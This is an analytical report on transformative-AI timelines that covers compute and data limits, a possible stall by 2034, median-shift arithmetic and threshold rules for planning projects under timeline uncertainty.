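Since about 2020, AI developers have improved their systems largely by using more computing power each year, paid for with fast-growing budgets. Spending, electricity supply, chip production and the stock of human text cannot keep growing at the pace this requires. Many forecasters therefore thought transformative AI had an unusually good chance of arriving in the years up to about 2030, and might take far longer if it did not arrive by then.

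### How fast computing power can grow

The sums involved give only a rough idea of when the money will run out. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, compared this with the data centre planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, which was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026. The Abilene data centre would have about 160 times as much computing power, which means growth of 3.55 times a year over four years.

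Better chips explain only a small part of this growth, since a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing power each year. The rest came from larger budgets. The biggest training systems cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov put the Abilene site at $22 billion to $28 billion. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible. It would cost $770 billion in 2030, which looked unaffordable unless AI had become far more useful by then.

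Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. If growth slows from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year, the same increase takes 3.7 times as long. On Nesov's numbers, the computing power of training systems grows about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050.

Some replies to the post argued for a milder slowdown. One commenter assumed that chip production would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and that the chips would improve by a factor of 1.2 a year. Together these give growth by a factor of 1.56 a year, which would shorten the second 2,000-fold increase from 22 years to about 17. Chipmakers could also cut their large profit margins, but Nesov calculated that this would give a one-time saving of less than three years.

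Another commenter expected AI progress to slow some time after growth in computing power does. Developers take time to learn how to use much larger systems, and they can keep finding better algorithms with the computers they have. If growth in computing power slows sharply by 2029, AI progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

### Why larger projects take longer

Growth could slow even if investors stay willing to pay. In 2025 Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI looked at lead times, the time between planning an AI project and deploying its model. As projects get bigger, developers have to build things they could previously rent or buy.

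| What the developer needs | Investment in computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
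| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. These delays accumulate because, with such large sums at stake, investors will probably wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next. Epoch's example is OpenAI, which had over $15 billion of computing power in 2025 and was expanding it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030.

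By a rough calculation, longer lead times delay the date by about five years. A 2.2-fold step is about a third of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so if a tenfold increase adds about a year, each step takes about four months longer than the one before. Over five steps, the extra delays are 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 months, which add up to five years and match Epoch's adjusted date of around 2035. Epoch allows that a tenfold increase might add as little as four months, which would make the date about 2032.

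Companies can shorten some of these lead times. xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could probably speed up power plants and permits. A company can also keep increasing the size of its largest training runs for a year or two after growth in its total computing power slows, by giving those runs a bigger share of that power. Epoch still expects a slowdown despite these options.

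The assumption that investors will wait for results looks weaker now than it did in 2025. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it does not represent a trillion-dollar cluster. But the companies did not wait for the previous round of spending to pay off. The physical lead times and the limits on chip-making machines that Wiblin describes still apply.

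### Whether data will run out

Nesov also expected a shortage of text. Many leading models are sparse, meaning that only a small part of the network processes each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computing power, but a sparse model needs several times as much text to make the best use of its computing power. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model trained at the Abilene site in 2026 could use 400 trillion tokens. Developers of two open models had recently reported training on 36 trillion and 40 trillion. They could repeat the text about five times with little loss, for up to 200 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the $140 billion system of 2028 could use 1,400 trillion.

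AI progress may continue despite the shortage of training text. Developers can filter data better and generate synthetic text, as Patel describes. They can also train on video or use the computing power for something other than predicting text.

One alternative is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In 2025, Nesov was unsure how far this could go. An early study had found that models trained this way did better on a single attempt than models without the training. When both had enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the test, the models without it did better. That suggested the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. Later results have weakened this worry, at least in mathematics, where AI has since solved famous open problems. It remains more serious in fields where nobody can check an answer quickly.

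### From computing power to capability

How much a slowdown in computing power would delay AI depends on how closely the two are linked. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modeled this link for METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

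The derivation uses four quantities: the time horizon Y, the computing power C that a developer uses for training, the computing power E that it uses for experiments, and the efficiency of its algorithms A. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so the time horizon depends on A and C multiplied together:

Y = F(AC)

Write g for a growth rate in logarithmic terms, so that going from fourfold to twofold growth a year counts as halving it. If a 1% increase in AC raises the time horizon by γ%, then:

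g_Y = γ(g_C + g_A)

The next step is to explain where better algorithms come from. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of ideas, in which progress depends on experiments and gets harder as the algorithms improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Dividing both sides by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. For g_A to hold steady, E^λ and A^β have to grow at the same rate, so λg_E = βg_A, or g_A = (λ/β)g_E. When computing power is growing as fast as it is now, algorithmic progress settles at this rate within months.

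Finally, suppose that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's computing power. Both then grow at the same rate as the total, g, which gives the main result:

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β)g

Time horizons and OpenAI's computing power both grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving g halves g_Y. The paper's estimates are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β, so the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as computing power. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, as it did from 2019 to 2025. If computing power grows only twofold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

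The model predicts that, with the same algorithms, time horizon plotted against training compute should form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude, and inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. After they allowed for differences between models and benchmarks, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% with a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute.

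The fit is good, but two model families are not much evidence, and the line flattens slightly at the top. If that flattening is real, each further gain needs more computing power than the last, so a slowdown in the growth of computing power would delay progress more. When the forecast includes the flattening, AI that can do one-week tasks arrives seven years late instead of two.

For their main projection, the researchers took OpenAI's forecast of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and extended the final growth rate beyond 2030. In this projection, AI completes month-long tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. The delay grows to seven years for 80% reliability, because AI reaches that harder milestone later and more of the progress towards it happens at the slower rate.

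All of this depends on the strong assumption that only computing power limits algorithmic progress. Adding researchers, human or AI, makes no difference in the basic model, so it rules out a software-only singularity from the start. In an appendix that adds human researchers, halving the growth in computing power slows time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The appendix does not include AI researchers whose numbers and abilities grow quickly, which is the case that matters most in late 2026.

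### An example with current numbers

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that AI models' time horizon on METR's mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the current pace, AI would reach 167 hours in about nine and a half months, in September 2027. If the pace halved immediately, it would take about 19 months, until June 2028. If growth became 3.7 times slower, as in Nesov's slowdown, it would take about three years.

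If progress slowed to half its current pace, the doubling time would be 7.2 months, almost exactly the trend from 2019 to 2025. GPT-4 and the first reasoning models came out in those years, so a return to that pace would not be a stall. This report defines a stall as a long period when capabilities grow far more slowly than before, which would require a much larger drop.

These dates also make both of the 2025 projection's dates for month-long tasks, 2029 and 2033, look late. *METR Time Horizons*, another forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a large share of computing budgets. That slowdown had not appeared by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months still means roughly tenfold growth a year.

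The starting point of 27 hours is less certain than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, month-long tasks would then be anywhere from five to 14 months away.

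Multiplying the length of tasks AI can do by the same factor may not be equally difficult at every length, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost regularly with task length, but this pattern could change for tasks that take a month.

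### What the evidence of late 2026 shows

The strongest evidence against an early stall is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found the acceleration that moved many forecasts in November. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

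If AI caused much of the acceleration, a model in which extra research labour makes no difference is hard to defend. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, which some economists had endorsed. Davidson still thinks bottlenecks could appear a bit later, and always considered that the most plausible version of the argument. Researchers may also need increasingly large training runs to find better algorithms, if some emerge only at larger scales.

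Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the speed-up may be hard to sustain. Capabilities depend on training compute and algorithms. Growth in training compute did not accelerate, so algorithms must have improved perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes labour and experiments. If the two are equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to perhaps ten times. AI's contribution has to keep growing to sustain the new pace without more computing power.

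The formula in Whitfill and colleagues' appendix gives a sense of how much such an increase could offset. If computing power grows fourfold a year and effective research labour grows tenfold, halving the growth in computing power slows the growth of the time horizon by about 28%. The horizon still grows slightly faster than it did with ordinary hiring. But AI systems that do research need chips to run on, so a real shortage of computing power would probably slow the growth in labour too.

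The METR finding itself also has weaknesses. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Most of the published evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes reinforcement learning easiest.

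METR's newer tests suggest that models' judgement lags behind their performance on verifiable tasks. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If choosing a research direction depends on the same kind of judgement, automated research could slow down well before people become unnecessary.

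Data from inside AI companies casts even more doubt on METR's trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of that trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. The extrapolation predicts that by the start of September 2026, AI will complete tasks that take people 26.7 hours with 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies estimates of about 12 and 9 minutes. Critics replied that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies and that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is too large to ignore, and Naam finds that OpenAI's figure was also growing much more slowly than the extrapolation.

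Financial evidence also points towards a stall, though on a different timescale. The Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026, the day METR published its assessment of Anthropic (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data-centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, 2026). An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026).

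Lower share prices can make it harder for companies to pay for growth. The Next Web's October report found that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more on operations and investment than they were taking in. To keep expanding, a company in that position has to use savings, borrow or sell shares, and a lower share price makes selling shares more expensive and may make lenders more cautious. Investors have not abandoned AI, as Newsroom America also notes that Anthropic had a blockbuster stock-market listing that autumn. But Nesov's trend requires the cost of the largest systems to more than double every year, so growth in computing power would slow sharply even if spending only levelled off.

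Construction times help reconcile the METR report with the fall in shares. Large data centres take one to three years to build, so companies have probably already built or started most of the computing power they will use in 2027. If investors pull back now, the effect on computing power will mostly come in 2028 to 2030, and the effect on AI may come later. METR's finding of no obvious bottleneck covers only the next year. It makes a stall before 2028 look unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the early 2030s.

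### The chance of a stall by 2034

No published forecast gives a probability for exactly this event, but three rough estimates are a starting point. All are judgements, and only the first comes from the example forecast.

1. Transformative AI has not arrived by the end of 2031. The example forecast makes this 38% likely.
2. If so, growth in computing power has slowed sharply by then. This seems about 70% likely, because spending will be hard to sustain if AI has still not transformed the economy.
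3. If both are true, neither AI researchers nor new ideas make up for the lost computing power before the end of 2034. This seems about 60% likely. The failure of automated research to bring about transformative AI by 2031 would itself suggest that it is weaker than its supporters expect.

Multiplying these gives about 16%. The example forecast gives a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2034 or never, so a stall would account for most of that 25%. The other 9 percentage points would cover a deliberate slowdown, steady but slower progress, and AI that is very capable in the laboratory but slow to change the world.

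The result depends heavily on the first estimate. With the other two still at 70% and 60%, the chance of a stall is about 6% in the 80/10/10 variant and about 35% in the 10/15/75 variant. Someone who thinks automated research will soon get past its dependence on computing power should also lower the third estimate, and someone who finds Naam's data convincing should raise it.

### What a stall would look like

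AI would be much more capable when a stall began than it is in late 2026. If the growth rate of METR's time horizon halved today and growth stopped at the end of 2029, AI would by then succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person about six months, at least when a computer can check the result. It might still be poor at deciding which tasks were worth doing.

New models would keep appearing in the early 2030s, but each would be only a little better than the last. Companies would put off their largest data centres, and some AI developers would probably merge or fail. But chips would keep getting cheaper. At Nesov's rate of 1.4 times a year, the same money would buy ten times as much computing power after about seven years, so abilities that were expensive in 2030 could be cheap and widespread by 2037. Developers a year or two behind the leaders would find it easier to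 catch up.

Work would still change a great deal. Most organisations take years to adopt a new technology, and they would have time to do so without a better model making their plans obsolete every few months. Programmers, translators and analysts could still lose jobs or see their work change, even if AI never improved again. There would also be plenty to gain from making existing systems more reliable, given the difference between 27 hours on METR's tasks and a few minutes in OpenAI's own data. People would probably keep work that depends on judgement, physical presence or legal responsibility for longer than if AI kept improving quickly.

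A stall and a deliberate pause might look similar from outside for a year or two, since the best public models would barely improve in either case. But in a pause, developers would be holding back by choice or by law, and chip companies might do fairly well if customers kept buying computing power to run existing models.

Governments or companies could lift a pause in a day, but a stall would last until someone found a better method, AI earned enough to pay for another round of construction, or chips became cheap enough to make that round affordable. Someone could find a better method in any year and with little warning, so even a plan made for a stall needs to allow for some chance that transformative AI arrives soon.

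## Why the median alone is a poor basis for a plan

The example forecast has its median at the end of 2029. A second forecast that divided all the probability evenly between 2028, 2029, 2030 and 2031 would have the same median. Someone who knows only the median can't tell these forecasts apart, but they support very different plans. A project due to end in December 2031 has a 38% chance of finishing before transformative AI arrives under the example forecast, and no chance under the second. A project due to end in December 2027 has a 21% chance of being too late under the example forecast, and no chance of being too late under the second.

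### The case for a wide distribution

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of years because informed people still disagree about timelines. Anyone who holds a narrow range has to think that equally well-informed people with other dates are very unlikely to be right. But Ord points out that between equals, the other person sees things more clearly half the time. The people who disagree also come from different fields, and no individual is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

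Experts are often very unsure. Even Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, had a very wide distribution in early 2026, with a median of 2030. Ord calculates that it gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, because it was the most likely, would have ignored 65% of the probability.

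Kokotajlo's forecast has since shortened. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that by April 2026 his median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November he told Patel that he expects superintelligence in 2027. Earlier, his median for AGI had moved the other way, from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, according to the AI Futures Project. These changes are a reason to use wide distributions. If a careful forecaster's median can move by more than three years in twelve months and then move back, an interval only two years wide would have been overconfident.

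Some people with short timelines have been more confident. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would possibly arrive by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Someone that confident has little reason to prepare for a late scenario.

Ord's argument is weaker if the people who disagree are not equally reliable. METR's staff saw evidence inside Anthropic that outsiders could not see, and the forecasters who expect slower progress have the worse recent track record. Both are reasons to give forecasters who expect faster progress more weight than Ord's argument alone would suggest, though neither settles how far automated research would carry over to other work.

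The argument also concerns the width of a distribution more than its centre. The example forecast has a median eight years earlier than Ord's, but its 80% interval is still nearly 40 years long. Mowshowitz, whose timelines are much shorter than Ord's, similarly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs superintelligence to arrive after 2027 or if it has no fallback for a later arrival.

### How the median moves when nothing happens

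The median of a forecast moves as time passes, even if the forecaster learns nothing except that transformative AI has not arrived. Write S(t) for the survival probability at date t. If transformative AI has not arrived by date s, half of the remaining probability must lie before the new median m, so:

S(m) = S(s)/2

In the example forecast, S is 50% at the end of 2029. If transformative AI has not arrived by then, the new median is the end of 2034, when S reaches 25%. If it still has not arrived by that date, the next median is when S reaches 12.5%. At the assumed 3% a year, this takes about another 23 years, until 2057.

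| Date reached without transformative AI | Chance of getting this far, as seen from January 2027 | New median | Years until the new median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2027 | 100% | End of 2029 | 3.0 |
| Start of 2028 | 79% | Late summer 2031 | 3.7 |
| Start of 2029 | 63% | Spring 2033 | 4.3 |
| Start of 2030 | 50% | End of 2034 | 5.0 |
| Start of 2032 | 38% | Early 2044 | 12.1 |
| Start of 2035 | 25% | Late 2057 | 22.8 |

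Up to 2030, each year without transformative AI moves the median 20 months later, even though the forecaster is still using the yearly chances written down in January 2027. The median moves because the early dates have been ruled out and the remaining probability is more spread out.

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) work through a more familiar case in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*. A tourist reaches a bus stop at 11:30 p.m. Buses in the city come every half hour, but only 60% of the routes run this late, and the stop has no timetable. At first there is a 60% chance that a bus will come by midnight. If none comes, the chance falls to 56% after five minutes, 43% after 15 and 20% after 25. The tourist's beliefs about the city's buses stay the same throughout, but the median arrival time, at first 11:55, has moved to midnight by 11:40. After that the bus probably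 isn't coming at all, so there is no median.

During the wait at the bus stop, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rises from 10% to 20%, because the remaining probability is spread over less time. In the example forecast, the yearly chance of transformative AI falls instead. In both cases, the chance of arrival by a fixed date falls as the wait continues.

People who rule out failure miss this second effect. Falk and colleagues illustrate this with the story in which Sherlock Holmes is certain that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust makes him more hopeful about the next, but never makes him doubt his theory. Similarly, if transformative AI had not arrived by the start of 2031, the forecaster who put all the probability on 2028 to 2031 would have to assign a 100% chance to its arrival that year.

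If the median date passes without transformative AI, that does not by itself refute the forecast, since the forecaster gave that outcome a 50% chance. Even a rival who had been certain of it would become only twice as credible relative to the forecaster. The 10/15/75 variant gives a 90% chance of no arrival by the end of 2029, so its odds relative to the example forecast would rise by a factor of 1.8. Someone who had trusted the two equally would then put 64% on the slower one, which is a modest change. The 80/10/10 variant would lose much more credibility, because it gives only a 20% chance of no arrival by then. Even odds between it and the 10/15/75 variant would become 82% to 18% in favor of the slower one.

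How much a year without AGI should change a forecast depends on how likely the forecaster thought AGI was to arrive that year. Epoch AI describes a method that counts each year since 1956, when researchers first seriously tried to build AGI, as a failed trial. The method depends heavily on a subjective choice of how likely the first trial was to succeed. By 2021 there had been 65 failures, so one more would make little difference. Another year without AGI would be much stronger evidence to someone who expects it within three years.

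Ord notes that most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened, and he worries that anyone associated with the date will then lose credibility. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog wrote that they had lost some trust in the forecasters because a shift from 2027 to 2031 looked like such a drastic slowdown. In the same discussion, the group explained that more data could make its forecasts less certain, because signs of slower progress spread the probability over more years in the late tail, when computing power and the research workforce are also growing more slowly.

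### Discounting a project by its chance of finishing in time

The survival probability gives a simple way to compare a slow project with a quick one. Suppose a project takes until date T, is worth V if it finishes before transformative AI arrives, and is worth nothing otherwise. Its expected value is V × S(T). To beat an alternative that pays A immediately, it needs:

V/A > 1/S(T)

For a five-year project that starts in January 2027, S(T) is about 38% in the example forecast. The project must therefore be worth at least 2.6 times as much as the immediate alternative.

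| Project length | 80/10/10: value kept, multiple needed | Example forecast: value kept, multiple needed | 10/15/75: value kept, multiple needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 34%, 2.9 | 63%, 1.6 | 93%, 1.1 |
| 3 years | 20%, 5.0 | 50%, 2.0 | 90%, 1.1 |
| 5 years | 15%, 6.6 | 38%, 2.6 | 84%, 1.2 |
| 8 years | 10%, 10 | 25%, 4.0 | 75%, 1.3 |
| 10 years | 9%, 10.6 | 24%, 4.3 | 71%, 1.4 |

Someone who planned by the median alone would make a yes-or-no decision about each project. Under the example forecast, they would reject every five-year project as too late, even though such a project keeps 38% of its value. Under the 10/15/75 variant, which has a median of about 2048, they would treat the same project as completely safe and overlook a 16% chance of failure.

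The table also shows that speed matters most for shorter projects. Under the example forecast, cutting a five-year project to two years raises the value it keeps from 38% to 63%. Cutting a ten-year project to eight raises it only from 24% to 25%, because if transformative AI has not arrived within eight years, it probably will not arrive in the next two either.

Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish before it has much influence. Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, so a book kept 80% of its expected value and had to be only 1.25 times as good as an immediate alternative to match it. Ord had thought there was no time for another book after *The Precipice*, which is about threats to humanity's future, but now considers that argument much weaker than it seemed.

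The 80% depends on Ord's forecast from early 2026. Under the example forecast, the same book would keep less than half as much. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. That margin is probably large enough under the example forecast, but it may not be under the 80/10/10 variant, where a five-year project has to be 6.6 times as good.

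Some slow projects do succeed on that scale. In 2009, Ord and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. Seventeen years later, more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord estimates that together they have thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But this is a success picked in hindsight, and an estimate of V for a new organisation has to include the chance that it fails for reasons unrelated to AI.

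The formula also assumes that the project pays off all at once. If a five-year project delivers a fifth of its value at the end of each year, it keeps about 55% under the example forecast. If it takes five years and then pays off evenly over the following ten, as a long qualification might, it keeps only about 24%. The arrival of transformative AI might also leave some of the value intact. If a fraction r survives, the expected value becomes:

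V × [S(T) + (1 − S(T)) × r]

If r is 30%, the five-year project keeps about 57% of its value. Ord adds that some work, such as AI safety research, may be worth more now because few people are doing it, and that in some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

An uncertain planner also has to be careful about what to average. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains that biologists and economists use the same kind of discounting for stored food and loaned money. If the hazard rate of losing the reward is a constant λ, the reward's expected value after time t is proportional to e^(−λt). Someone who doesn't know λ should calculate this for each possible rate and average the results. The averaged discount is milder for long waits than a constant rate would suggest.

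For the planner who gives equal weight to the fast view (40% a year) and the slow view (3%), a five-year project keeps 8% of its value under the fast view and 86% under the slow one, for an average of 47%. If the planner instead averages the yearly chances first and uses 21.5% throughout, the project appears to keep only 30%. For a ten-year project, the correct answer is 37%, but this shortcut gives 9%. Long projects get most of their expected value from the possibility that the slow view is right, and the shortcut greatly understates that value.

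### Whether uncertainty excuses inaction

A common worry about wide distributions is that they let people believe whatever they like. Ord expects that if experts say both 2028 and 2045 are credible, many government ministers will pick 2045 and carry on as before. Ord compares such a minister to the mayor of a town beside a volcano with a 20% chance of erupting next year. Experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt, but the mayor would be irresponsible to assume that.

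The volcano also shows how the median can mislead. If the chance of an eruption stayed at 20% a year, the median date would be just over three years away. A mayor who therefore planned on three quiet years would be ignoring a 49% chance of an eruption in that time. The example forecast gives transformative AI almost the same yearly chance until the end of 2029.

Even a wide distribution limits what a planner can reasonably assume. Someone who accepts the example forecast must also accept that a project finishing at the end of 2034 will probably be too late, and that a plan that works only if transformative AI arrives before 2030 has a 50% chance of failing. Either is still worth choosing only if the payoff is large enough to justify the risk.

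Ord wants governments to hedge against early arrival now instead of waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He argues that it probably won't go away until the events are already happening, when only blunt and hurried responses will be possible. That seems right about waiting for certainty, but some waiting is reasonable. METR's November report moved several forecasts substantially, so someone who could have put off a decision by a month without much harm might have been glad they did. Longer delays are riskier. Under the example forecast, a government that waits until the start of 2029 for a clearer picture has a 37% chance of being too late.

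### When the median is the right number

For some decisions, the median is the right number to use. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out which single number is best for different ways of weighing errors. If the harm from an error grows in proportion to its size, and being early is as bad as being equally late, the median gives the lowest expected harm. If the harm grows with the square of the error, the mean is best. When early and late errors are not equally harmful, the best choice may be another quantile, such as the date by which arrival is 25% likely.

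Suppose a company rents an office that it will no longer need after transformative AI arrives. Each year of the lease after that date wastes $100,000 in rent. If the lease ends too early, each extra year on a short-term contract costs $100,000 more than the lease would have. Because a year too long costs as much as a year too short, the company should sign a lease until the median date, which is the end of 2029 in the example forecast. Few important decisions have equal costs for being too early and too late.

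The median is also a good way to compare forecasters, provided they use the same milestone and report the same statistic. People asked for their "best prediction" may give a mean, a median or a mode. In the example forecast, the mean is early 2039, the median is the end of 2029 and the mode is 2027. The long tail makes the mean this late, and the mean depends heavily on the guess of 3% a year after 2034. At 2% it would be 2043, and if there were any chance that transformative AI never arrives, it would be infinite. The median would stay at the end of 2029 in all three cases.

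Gneiting simulated what can go wrong when forecasters predict one statistic but are scored on another. A statistician knew exactly how a volatile asset price was generated and predicted its mean each day. A pessimist predicted the same very low number every day. The pessimist did slightly better on average absolute error, which rewards predicting the median.

Even a fair comparison of medians can make people seem further apart than they are. Erdil's and Kokotajlo's medians are more than a decade apart, but they are much closer on the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil put at around 20% and Kokotajlo at over 50% when speaking to Patel. Those two probabilities are more useful than the medians for a plan that has to work until 2029.

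The median is also useful for tracking the direction in which one person's views change over time. The AI Futures Project could reconstruct Kokotajlo's median back to 2018 because it had more past records of his median than of any other number. His median fell from roughly 2070 in 2018 to about 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November 2020.

But some of the movement in a median comes only from the passage of time. If someone who holds the example forecast reports a median of late summer 2031 in January 2028, they have learned nothing except that 2027 went by without transformative AI. If they still report the end of 2029, their median hasn't moved, but they have become more confident in an early arrival. They would have to put the chance for each of the next two years at about 29%, up from 21% in their original forecast.

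## What it costs to act on the wrong timeline

A plan can go wrong because transformative AI arrives later or sooner than the planner expected. If it arrives later, the planner may have spent savings, abandoned training or lost the trust of people they warned. If it arrives sooner, a student may still be halfway through a degree, or a government halfway through drafting a law. These errors are seldom equally harmful, so two people who agree completely about timelines can sensibly make different plans.

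False alarms can do harm even when nobody loses money. A contributor to *Enough about AI timelines*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who dropped good projects for worse ones because they treated the median timeline as a deadline.

Some preparation is useful whether or not transformative AI arrives soon, so less effort is wasted if the alarm is false. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, argues that planning for demanding scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

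### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that transformative AI arrives early. Let A be the cost of a false alarm, and U the extra cost of being unprepared when it does arrive early. Preparing has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and not preparing has an expected cost of pU. Preparing is better when p is above the break-even probability:

p* = A/(A + U)

If being unprepared is nine times as bad as a false alarm, p* is 10%. The example forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2029, so preparing is clearly right. Even the slow 10/15/75 variant gives exactly 10%, which makes preparing and not preparing equally good. People who disagree by decades about the median could therefore agree on this decision.

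Doctors use the same rule. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, with lung cancer, where they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. The formula can also be used to infer how someone weighs the two errors from the probability at which they act. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a treatment threshold of 5% implies that missing the disease would be 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. A planner who refuses to prepare at a 50% probability similarly implies that a false alarm would be worse than being caught unprepared.

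Weather forecasters write the rule differently. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) compares the cost of protection, C, with the loss, L, that an unprotected person suffers in bad weather, and recommends protection when p is above C/L. A person who protects pays C whether or not the bad weather comes, so A equals C and U equals L − C. With C = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is again 10%.

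This version assumes that preparing prevents the whole loss. If a household's savings replace only half the income it loses to AI, preparing prevents a loss of 5 instead of 10, and the break-even probability rises to 20%. If preparing prevents only a tenth of the loss, it is not worth doing even when arrival is certain.

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against a subtler mistake, counting the same uncertainty twice. A worker could let p be the chance of transformative AI by 2029 and reduce the expected loss to allow for the chance of keeping their job, or let p be the chance of losing their job to AI by 2029 and count the loss in full. Someone who uses the chance of job loss, which is lower, and also reduces the loss will prepare too little.

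A false alarm does more harm to anyone who needs other people to act on their warnings, because it loses them credibility, as Ord describes in his essay for Forethought. Roulston and Smith's *The boy who cried wolf* includes this effect in the weather forecasters' model by adding the share of people who obey a warning. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a loss of 10, and protection costs 1. If everyone obeys the warning, the expected cost per person is 1. If only half do, it is 3, because the others face an expected loss of 5. A false alarm that halves the response to the next such warning therefore costs an extra 2. Adding this to the original cost of 1 raises the break-even probability from 10% to 25%. Someone who is only building up their own savings can ignore this extra cost.

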